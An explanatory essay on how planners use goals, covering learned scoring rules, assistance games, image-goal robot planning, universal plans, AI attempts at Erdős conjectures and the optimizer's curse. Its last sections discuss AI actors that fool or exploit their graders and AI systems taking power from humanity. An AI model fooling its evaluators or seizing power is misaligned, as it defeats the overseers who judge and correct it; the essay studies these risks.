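The rule "10 − 0.5 × minutes − 3 × dents" fits all three. Under this rule, a smooth 9-minute route scores 5.5 and a 5-minute route over potholes that dents the parcel once scores 4.5, so the planner chooses the smooth route. It follows from her scores that a dent is as bad as six minutes of delay, though nobody told the planner this.

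The examples cover only trips of 5 to 7 minutes. If the customer leaves after 15 minutes, a later delivery is worthless, but the rule still gives a clean 16-minute delivery a score of 2. The dispatcher can correct this by scoring some late deliveries and having the program learn again, without rewriting any code. Until she does, the planner will use the rule where it is wrong, and a powerful search may select plans because the rule scores them too high.

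Many game-playing programs learn to evaluate positions, which resembles learning a criterion but serves a different purpose. Deep Blue used a hand-written formula to evaluate positions in the middle of a game, while the Go program AlphaGo used a neural network that had learned to estimate how likely a position was to lead to a win. In both cases people had fixed winning as the criterion, whereas the dispatcher's program learned what counts as a good delivery.

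### Goals inferred from a person's actions

People can also leave the planner uncertain about the goal and let it learn the goal during the task. Researchers call this an assistance game. The person and the planner act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that the reward depends on. The planner must infer the goal from what the person does. It can start helping before it is sure, and the person can correct it through further actions.

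Earlier researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the block-building game Minecraft. The person has to build a house and sees a transparent blueprint of it, which the assistant does not see. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and place or break blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns one point, and each incorrect one loses one.

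If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, its expected reward for placing it is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so placing the block pays only if the assistant is more than 50% sure. Suppose it thinks that a certain position will be part of a wall with probability 0.3. Placing a block there has an expected reward of −0.4. If the person then builds towards that position and the probability rises to 0.9, the same action is worth 0.8. The scoring rule hasn't changed, but the assistant's ranking of plans has.

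Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard learning method that adjusts a system's behaviour according to its rewards and does not use search. The assistant at first knew little about the houses, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and it therefore learned to build almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search.

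AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates how well a board position will turn out. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The search repeatedly simulates what happens next, step by step. At each step, it picks an action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the person, and calculates the expected reward from the predicted house. It favours actions that led to high rewards in earlier simulations.

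Training required a simulated person to work with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that only maximized reward predicted human actions poorly and built much faster than people, while those that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. After ten minutes, the real people had finished 80% of the house on average, and the best imitator had finished 41%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning and finished 75% in the same time.

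They tested the trained assistants on 1,000 building sessions with this simulated person and houses from outside the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do and does it | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, with further training to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
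| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

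In an earlier comparison with a different simulated person, the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. The assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house without search and 27.0% with it. Search had produced a good policy during training, and the assistant no longer needed it while building.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that this approach removes an incentive to deceive. An assistant that learns from people's ratings can gain by fooling them, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on the true goal. But in their experiment the true goal was a stored blueprint, so a program could calculate the reward exactly during training. The researchers also wrote the scoring rule and chose the houses from which the assistant learned, leaving only the particular house unknown. For language models, they suggest using a large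 collection of written tasks as the possible goals and having a second model judge whether the assistant has completed them, but they have not built this.

### Goals given as images

A picture can specify a goal that would be tedious to put into words or formulas, such as the exact position of a cup on a table. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner that is given its goals as pictures. In its world model, an encoder turns a camera image into a large array of numbers. A predictor then calculates the next array from the current one, the position of the robot's arm and a possible action.

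The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, which had no labels for the task, whether the attempt succeeded, or the reward.

To give the robot a goal, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The encoder turns the image into an array, and the planner scores each action by the distance between the predicted array and this goal array. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If the arrays had only two numbers and the goal was (3, 1), an action with a predicted array of (2, 1) would have a distance of 1 + 0 = 1, and an action with a predicted array of (0, 2) would have a distance of 3 + 1 = 4, so the planner would prefer the first action.

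The robot has too many possible actions to check them all, so the planner draws 800 at random, keeps those with the smallest distances and draws new ones that resemble them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the average of the final distribution, and the planner starts again from the new camera image. In one reaching test, the best-scoring action had the right direction but only about half the right length. Replanning after each action compensates for errors like this, and in three reaching tests the arm came within 4 centimetres of its target.

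The researchers compared this planner with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo also received goal images, but it chose actions without searching. Both controlled robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the robot video, with ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
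| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box it is holding | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The difference may not be due to search alone, because the two systems also had different networks and training data. A second comparison shows how much a planner depends on its world model. The researchers ran the same search method with Cosmos, a model that predicts video. Choosing each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, although the search considered only a tenth as many candidates. With Cosmos, the planner reached the target in 80% of trials but never managed to pick up an object and place it.

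For the pick-and-place tasks, a person had to supply two more images, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final image for 4. These images are subgoals, much like those in a hierarchical goal network, and they break up the task for the planner. It needs them because it looks only one action ahead. With only the final image, moving the empty gripper towards the object might not bring the scene any closer to the goal. Planning further ahead would solve this in principle, but prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

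Image goals have other drawbacks. The user must have a picture of a result that does not exist yet, and *V-JEPA 2* suggests that language would often be more natural. An image also contains details the user may not care about. If someone has moved a lamp since the goal picture was taken, the lamp's new position adds to the distance, even though it has nothing to do with the cup.

### Sampling from ordinary plans

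A planner can also start from what people usually do. Suppose a model M gives each plan the probability that an ordinary driver would choose it. M could come from delivery records or from a language model that has learned how people write about such tasks. The planner draws plans from M and keeps the first one that passes a goal test. Statisticians call this conditioning M on success.

Suppose the records for trips from S to G contain three routes. The third cuts across a pedestrian square that isn't on the courier's map.

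| Plan | Share of ordinary trips, M | Travel time | Utility, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 0.70 | 7 minutes | 0 |
| Through B | 0.29 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| Across the square | 0.01 | 3 minutes | 2 |

If the goal is to arrive within 6 minutes, only the last two plans pass. They make up 0.30 of ordinary trips, so the planner needs 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3, draws on average. It returns the route through B with probability 0.29 / 0.30, or about 97%, and the route across the square about 3% of the time. This requires a goal test but no utility function.

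If the dispatcher wants faster trips without a fixed deadline, the planner can use the utilities in the table, which count each two minutes saved as one unit. It multiplies each plan's probability in M by a factor that grows with its utility:

p is proportional to M · exp(βu),

where p is the new probability and β determines how strongly utility counts. With β = 1, the three products are 0.70, 0.29 × 2.72 = 0.79 and 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.07. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. A planner that maximizes utility would take the route across the square every time.

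The formula is itself the answer to a maximization problem, but the planner is choosing a set of probabilities instead of a single plan. It maximizes

average utility − KL(p‖M) / β.

KL(p‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over all plans. It is zero if p equals M, and it becomes large if p favours plans that are rare in M. To find the best p, let Z be the sum of all the products M · exp(βu), and let q be the probabilities that the formula gives, M · exp(βu) / Z. Substituting q turns the quantity to maximize into

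(ln Z − KL(p‖q)) / β.

Z doesn't depend on p, and KL(p‖q) is never negative, so the maximum occurs when KL(p‖q) = 0, which means p = q. The next table shows this for the courier with β = 1.

| How the planner chooses | Average utility | KL(p‖M) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary drivers do | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| By the formula | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Always across the square | 2.00 | 4.61 | −2.61 |

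At β = 0, the planner copies ordinary drivers. At β = 5, it crosses the square about 83% of the time, and as β grows further it approaches pure maximization. But with a yes-or-no goal, where every success has a utility of 1 and every failure 0, a large β removes the failures and leaves the successes in their ordinary proportions. The result is the same as drawing from M and discarding the failures, so the planner still favors the route through B to the square by 29 to 1.

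A simpler method is to draw a few plans and take the best. With five draws from M, the courier goes through A 17% of the time, through B 78% and across the square 5%. The courier rarely crosses the square because that route usually isn't among the five plans. With 500 draws it almost always is, and the planner chooses it more than 99% of the time. Sampling keeps plans ordinary only while the number of draws is too small to be likely to include an unusual plan.

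M can contain knowledge that the criterion leaves out. The utility in the example counts only minutes, but few drivers cross the square, perhaps because people are walking there. The planner therefore tends to avoid the square too, although nobody specified that it should. It would also reproduce drivers' bad habits, and it may need many draws to find a good plan that people rarely use. If only one ordinary plan in a million meets the goal, finding one takes a million draws on average.

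## Why step-by-step instructions become impractical

A planner that samples from ordinary trips can use only what drivers already do. A written procedure depends even more on foresight, because its author must choose the steps before the robot starts. Critics of step-by-step instructions argue that this gets harder as problems grow and planners improve, because the author may have too many situations to plan for, may not know any method that works, or may be worse at the task than the planner.

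### Too many situations to list

The courier's map had four roads. Suppose the robot moves to a town with 30 roads, each of which can be open or closed. There are then 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations, and each extra road doubles that number. A dispatcher writing a reaction table with one row per combination would need 34 years at one row per second, and the table would cover only one starting place.

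AI researchers argued about such tables in the late 1980s. Schoppers had proposed in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that a planner, rather than a person, should build the table. Given a goal and a description of the actions, the planner works out a reaction for every anticipated situation, and the robot looks up what to do at each moment. Schoppers called the result a universal plan.

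In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that such a table would be too large to store, even if building it took no effort. A machine could store a table in compressed form, so he calculated how small an electronic circuit could replace it. The circuit consists of gates that each turn two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output.

Suppose the robot has n yes-or-no sensors that can take any combination of values, and has to make a single decision, such as whether to take the road to A. Each of the 2ⁿ situations can have either answer, so the number of different tables is

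2^(2ⁿ).

There are far fewer small circuits. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from one of the n sensors or g gates. The number of circuits with g gates and one output is therefore at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + 1).

With 30 roads, there are 2 to the power of 1,074 million tables, but a million gates can form only about 2 to the power of 44 million circuits, so almost none of the tables can be built with a million gates. By the same formula, almost all of them need more than 20 million gates, and with 60 roads, almost all need more than 10 quadrillion.

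Ginsberg's examples suggest why a good response might depend on so many details. Schoppers had argued for universal plans using the example of a baby who wanders around knocking over blocks. Ginsberg imagines trying to stack two blocks while the baby keeps moving the first one. After a few failed attempts, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, since he can discipline his own more effectively.

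### Rules that cover many situations

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary tables, whereas real tasks have structure. By the same count, computer vision would need an impossibly large circuit, because a picture has so many pixels. In the town with 30 roads, the rule "if S–B and B–G are open, go through B" covers 2²⁸ situations, a quarter of the table.

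Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman's program Blockhead solves a more general version of the task, copying any stack of blocks it sees. A circuit with 152 gates makes its decisions, and a separate visual system keeps a few markers on points in the scene and reports what lies under them.

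Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that one, it puts them on the table. It then moves the block into place, shifts its marker one block up the original stack and repeats the process until the marker is over empty space. Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit can be small because most details don't matter. For example, Blockhead doesn't need to identify the blocks it removes when it clears another block.

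Ginsberg had already criticized an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem because its sensors were designed for that problem, including one that measured how much of the word was finished. Blockhead is less open to this criticism, since finding a block and moving a marker upwards are useful in many tasks. But its visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, so Chapman had not shown that it could work from real images.

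*Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) attributes the reduction in plan size to variables, which let one rule apply to any object. For example, the rule "If something is on top of the block you need, move it to the table" works for any number of blocks. Schoppers found that with N blocks, the number of states grows roughly as Nᴺ, but the size of his universal plans grows only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 therefore multiplies the number of states by about 10¹⁶ and the plan size by 8.

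Chapman's reply refutes the counting argument as a general case against procedures. Ginsberg noticed that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so his count seemed to rule out planners too. He answered that people manage to work out what to do, and that machines might do the same if the environment behaves predictably. But Chapman pointed out that a predictable environment also makes short rules possible.

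The counting argument also applies to goals. An instructor who listed every acceptable outcome, or gave every outcome its own value, would have as much to write as the author of a reaction table. An arbitrary yes-or-no test on the state of 30 roads needs as many gates as an arbitrary decision. The goal "At G" is short only because it ignores the roads. The argument is therefore against long lists of actions or valued outcomes, and an instructor can avoid both by finding a general rule.

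Ginsberg's conclusion was also narrower than his title suggests. He argued that when something unlikely happens, the machine must either plan again or stay limited by what its designers foresaw, but he did not deny that designers could plan for every reasonably likely event. He accepted ready-made reactions for activities such as walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than careful thought. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans on similar grounds, as stored reactions that take up space but save time.

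### When a short algorithm is enough

The Tower of Hanoi is an even better example of a procedure that covers a huge number of situations. It has three pegs and a number of discs of different sizes. The player must bring all the discs to one peg, moving one at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The following rule works from any legal arrangement:

- If the largest disc is already on the target peg, use this rule to bring the smaller discs there.
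- Otherwise, use this rule to bring the smaller discs to the third peg, move the largest disc to the target, then use the rule again to bring the smaller discs on top of it.

Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, so 20 discs have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, arrangements, and the two sentences cover all of them. Moving a complete tower of 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, but the instructions do not get longer.

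The rule works because every version of the puzzle contains a smaller one. The smaller version can always be solved without moving the larger discs, since small discs can rest on any larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's method for stacking blocks is similarly general, as long as the table has room for every block.

A small change to the goal can make such a shortcut unusable. There are fast methods for solving a sliding-tile puzzle of any size, but no known fast method always solves it in the fewest moves. Bylander (1994) cites proofs that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard both for these puzzles and for stacking blocks. No known algorithm is always fast on an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

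In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom proved that some families of problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. A plan is small if its size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, fast if the time for each decision does too, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The conjecture is related to the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

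Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver must choose values that satisfy every clause. In the planning version, one action makes a variable true and another makes it false, and neither choice can be reversed. Other actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its three parts holds. The goal is to mark every possible clause, and clauses that aren't in the given puzzle are marked from the start.

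With n variables there are at most 8n³ clauses, so no plan needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps, or 222 for three variables. All puzzles with n variables have the same actions and goal, and differ only in the starting situation. Anyone with a complete universal plan for n variables could therefore solve any of these puzzles by following the plan and checking whether it reached the goal. If the universal plans were also small and fast, they would be small, fast solvers for a famously hard problem.

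In this example, the goal "tick every clause" takes three words to state, but no small and fast set of reactions achieves it in every case. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that the same is true of a particular town or warehouse. For the courier's 30 roads, A* is a short and fast algorithm that searches for a route once somebody supplies a destination.

Jonsson and Backstrom also show that a universal plan becomes possible if one of the requirements is dropped. If the plan may be huge, it can store an answer for every state and look it up quickly. If it may be slow, it can run a planner, take the first action of the shortest plan, and run the planner again after each step. This second program has the same length for every problem because it receives the actions and the goal as inputs, so the most general procedure is a planner with a goal.

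If the robot replans after every step, the planner has to find a shortest plan each time, or the robot may never arrive. Suppose the courier's planner returns S–A–S–B–G whenever the robot is at S and A–S–B–G whenever it is at A. Both plans reach G, but the robot will drive back and forth between S and A forever because it carries out only the first step of each plan.

Mathematics has a short general procedure too. A program could write out every text in order of length and check whether each one proves or disproves a given conjecture. If the axioms are enough to settle the conjecture, the program will eventually succeed. But an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so the program would never finish in practice. A practical program needs a better way to choose what to try, and it still needs a conjecture as its goal.

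### When the instructor doesn't know a method

Somebody has to discover a short algorithm before anybody can write it down. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Rubik's Cube in the dispute over tool AI. A person who has never solved a cube can state the goal, that each face should show a single colour, and can check at a glance whether it has been met. Many people also know a procedure that works from any position, although it takes far more moves than necessary.

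Requiring a solution "in at most 20 moves" adds five words to the goal, but working out a procedure that meets it took about 30 years. Researchers needed roughly 15 years to prove that some position requires 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody has worked out the shortest solution for every position, although checking the length of a proposed solution only requires counting its moves.

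Yudkowsky's conclusion was about planners. The 20-move solutions came from people who studied the structure of the Rubik's Cube, then wrote programs that used better methods than people use when planning unaided. A planner that improves on the best human solutions would have to do similar research and write similar programs. Its instructor couldn't list the steps of that research in advance, because each step's results determine what is worth trying next.

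This argument is weaker once somebody has found a method. Anyone can now run the 20-move algorithm without repeating the research, and a dispatcher who knows the fastest way across town loses nothing by giving the robot that route. A planner can also find the method itself, as in Schoppers's proposal, and produce a procedure that simpler machines can follow. Lack of knowledge is therefore an obstacle mainly for new problems, or for old ones where people want a better solution than the known procedure gives.

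### When the planner is better than the instructor

Nobody can write out the moves of a player who is better than they are at choosing moves. If a chess player could write down the move that a much stronger program would make in every position, they could follow these notes and win as often as the program does. The program would then not be stronger than the player.

The weaker player can still predict the result. According to the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect

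1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11,

or about 0.91 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The formula uses only the two ratings and contains no information about the moves. It does assume that both players are trying to win. If the stronger player wanted to keep as many pawns as possible, the prediction would fail, so a person who relies on a superior planner has to be right about its goal.

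One objection is that Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, though the programmers who specified every instruction in its code could not have done so themselves. The instructions specified how to examine continuations and compare the resulting positions, and the machine used them to calculate its moves. A programmer could follow the same instructions by hand, but examining a billion positions at one per second would take 32 years. The argument therefore applies to people with limited time, who cannot write out the moves but can write the search that finds them.

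A written procedure still works very well for machines that are better than people only at carrying out steps. A calculator is faster and more accurate at long division than the person who programmed it, although that person knows every step. Somebody who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere in a million moves, while a machine would not.

People also give useful steps to followers who are more skilled than they are, as when a patient tells a surgeon about an allergy and asks for a different drug. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) distinguishes between a plan that a machine executes like a program and a plan that works like instructions in ordinary language. Chapman later explained that a plan for an intelligent follower can be much simpler than the activity itself, because it needs to specify what to do only where the right course isn't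 clear. The follower can handle the rest sensibly. This saves the plan's author most of the work, but only if the follower understands the purpose of the instructions.

Game-playing programs offered early evidence that a machine could surpass its instructors. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games as examples. Its designers supplied the rules, a learning method and the goal of winning. Go is a favourable case, however, because the program could play against itself as often as needed and the rules always determined who had won.

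### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a stricter test because nobody yet knows the steps to solve them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as especially interesting and difficult.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on proving or disproving conjectures in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A checking program accepts a result only if every step is valid and the proof is about exactly the right statement. This gives the models a goal test for problems without a known solution. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300. The models had mathematical software and an offline library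 of 476,000 papers, but no internet access or human guidance.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third in the same run, but that attempt cost $405, which was over budget, so it did not count. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts using Astra with larger budgets and different setups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

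| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

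Instructions for proving Erdős's conjecture would have made the model look for a proof that does not exist. So would instructions for proving that the infinite graphs described in problem 74 exist. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that they did, but Astra proved that they don't. Because the goal was to prove or disprove each statement, the models could succeed even when the person who posed the problem had guessed wrong.

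The repeated solutions also fit the claim that people can sometimes predict success without predicting the method. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. Someone who had seen the first few successes could reasonably have expected another, but would have had trouble predicting which argument it would use.

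A checkable goal did not guarantee a solution. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, two to five for each, and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

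Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and the models had learned a great deal of mathematics in training. But nobody could have given them a procedure for these particular problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved a problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it themselves. They could not have supplied a procedure either.

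By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. It counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These later solutions did not have to follow the benchmark's rules on cost and human help, so they are weaker evidence of what a model can do with only a goal.

The instructors in these experiments still had a lot of work to do. Bloom had to choose problems whose solutions would matter, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Eighteen of the 68 conjectures had no Lean statement yet, so an AI system wrote them. Bloom checked each one against the original problem, because a proof of the wrong statement would have passed the test without answering Erdős's question.

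## What search does when the goal is incomplete

An instructor who gives a robot an everyday goal has never written down most of what she wants, so she rarely has an original version to check the goal against, like the one Bloom had for Erdős's problems.

### The garden

Suppose road B–G on the courier's map crosses a private garden. The dispatcher forgets about the garden and asks only for the fastest trip to G. The planner compares 5 minutes through B with 7 minutes through A and correctly returns S–B–G as the fastest route.

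The planner gives the garden no weight, so it would choose a route through the garden whether that saved two minutes or two seconds. If the dispatcher would accept a ten-minute delay to spare the garden, then by her own standard S–B–G counts as 5 + 10 = 15 minutes and S–A–G as 7.

A better world model doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the model contains only roads and travel times, the planner has no way to avoid the garden. But even if it also predicts exactly which flowers the robot will flatten, the planner still returns S–B–G, because its criterion doesn't depend on flowers.

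The fastest route is also more likely than the others to have a problem. Suppose 5 of the 100 routes across a town go through gardens. If gardens had nothing to do with speed, the fastest route would cross one about 5% of the time. But most roads bend around gardens, so a route through one tends to be shorter, and it has little traffic because considerate drivers stay out. The earlier route across the pedestrian square was probably fast for the same reasons.

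Writing a procedure can help the dispatcher notice something she left out. To write "S to B, then B to G", she has to think about road B–G, and she may then remember the garden. If she gives the robot a goal instead, she doesn't have to choose the steps, but she may never look at them.

### Valid goals with the wrong meaning

An instruction can also lose part of its meaning when a person or a language model translates it into a formal goal. Suppose the dispatcher types "take the parcel to G". The table shows four possible translations.

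| Formal goal | Well formed? | Achievable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parcel at", with the place missing | No | – | The planner rejects the goal |
| "Parcel at S and parcel at G" | Yes | No | The planner finds no plan |
| "Robot at G" | Yes | Yes | The robot drives to G without the parcel |
| "Parcel at G" | Yes | Yes | The robot delivers the parcel |

A program can detect the first two errors without knowing what the dispatcher meant. The third translation passes both checks, and a plan verifier will confirm that the plan achieves the stated goal. A test that checks only whether translations are well-formed or achievable therefore overstates how many are correct.

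Leaving out a condition can even make a translation look better. Every plan that achieves the complete goal also achieves the incomplete one, so the planner has at least as many plans to choose from, and the best one scores at least as well as before. In the example, the robot saves the time it would have spent loading and unloading.

A person can find such an error by comparing the translation with a correct version of the goal. Comparing the text isn't enough, because different formulas can have the same meaning. For example, if a parcel can only be at S, A, B or G or on the robot, then "at G" means the same as "not at S, A or B, and not on the robot". Without a correct version, the person has to read the formal goal or the plan and notice what is missing.

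### The optimizer's curse

A planner can choose badly even if its criterion includes everything that matters, because its scores contain errors. Suppose ten plans each have a true value of 0. A grader, which can be a person, a model or a formula, gives each plan a score. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between −1 and 1.

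Even when each plan's score is right on average, the highest score is too high on average, because the planner favours plans whose scores are overestimates. The overestimate tends to grow as the planner compares more plans.

| Plans compared | Average amount by which the best score is too high |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In this example it causes only disappointment, since all the plans are equally good. If the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the best score reflects real value and half is error. The best-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1, while the best-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. After the longer search, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by more, but the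 plan is also better.

This is no longer true if the scoring errors are enormous for a few plans. Suppose each plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misleading, meaning that it is only average but gets an extremely high score. A planner that comes across such a plan will choose it.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a misleading plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
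| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

More search improves the chosen plan at first, but searching further undoes that improvement. If the misleading plans were harmful instead of average, the longest searches would give worse results than picking a plan at random.

The analysts who described the curse also proposed a remedy, which is to start with an estimate of how good plans usually are and discount high scores accordingly. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of s, the planner should multiply each score by

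1 / (1 + s²).

Suppose one plan scores 3 but its error has a standard deviation of 3, while another scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The discounted scores are 3/10 = 0.3 and 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the planner should choose the second plan. But the planner must know how large the errors are. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, points out that if its estimates of error size are badly wrong for some plans, a very wide search will tend to find those plans.

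### Turner's case against maximizing grades

In 2022 Turner criticized a design in which one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. The actor's only goal is to find plans with the highest possible score. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, Turner argues, the actor's goal is to get high estimates rather than to make diamonds. The actor therefore has an incentive to look for plans that cause the grader to overestimate, and a more capable actor is more likely to find them.

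He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as "working hard" and "behaving well", or about actually working hard and behaving well. At first the son would study in either case. But if he cares about her ratings, he may notice that she is attracted to his gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near him. If the son becomes far more intelligent than she is, he may find an argument or a meaningless string of symbols that would make her give an absurdly high rating. If he cares about hard work itself, he has no use for such a plan, because it involves no hard work.

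The boy can choose plans by consulting his own model of his mother, without showing her anything, so Turner's argument is not about tampering with a real grader. It also doesn't apply to every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't searching for whatever plan would sound most fun. A designer can also use grades to train a system without making grades part of the system's goal.

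Turner argues that even simple goals have this problem. An AI that wants people to judge that it has picked five flowers can fool them, even if everyone knows what a flower is. He accepts one exception, a utility function that rewards only plans people have already written. He was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

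Turner claims that planning does not require any of this. In his main example, the boy who values hard work meets his friends before school, and they start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will be distracted in mathematics class and traces this to the conversation. He then adopts the subgoal of getting away and asks a friend about the homework. The boy has used a world model to find a plan, and he would give that plan a good rating. But he was looking for a way to work hard, not for the plan with the highest rating, and he never considered most of his options.

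### Replies to Turner

One commenter replied that searching for high-scoring plans is a useful technique that people may build into powerful AI systems or that the systems may learn on their own. Such systems might take power away from humanity, but nobody has a safe substitute for planning. In the commenter's view, the closest thing to a solution is a similar planner with a utility function that does not reward taking power.

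Turner answered that he wanted to avoid only designs that require a grader to withstand every plan an actor could find, not planning itself. He admitted he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, since an agent that cares directly about bad things would still be dangerous.

Another commenter argued that planning against a learned score is sometimes unavoidable. An AI system can copy existing behaviour or, in a game like Go, learn by playing against itself. If it can do neither, it has to predict the results of its actions and estimate how good those results are. Many of the problems for which people would most want a planner are like this, because nobody knows the steps and no rule determines whether the system has succeeded.

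Rohin Shah agreed that a planner can exploit errors in its grader, but he doubted that Turner's alternative avoids the problem, because somebody still has to give the boy the right values. The mother might accidentally produce a son who values challenging things that require hard work, so he takes harder and harder courses and his grades get worse. Similarly, a trainer who wants diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for plans that produce the pictures. The AI would then pursue pictures without trying to fool anyone.

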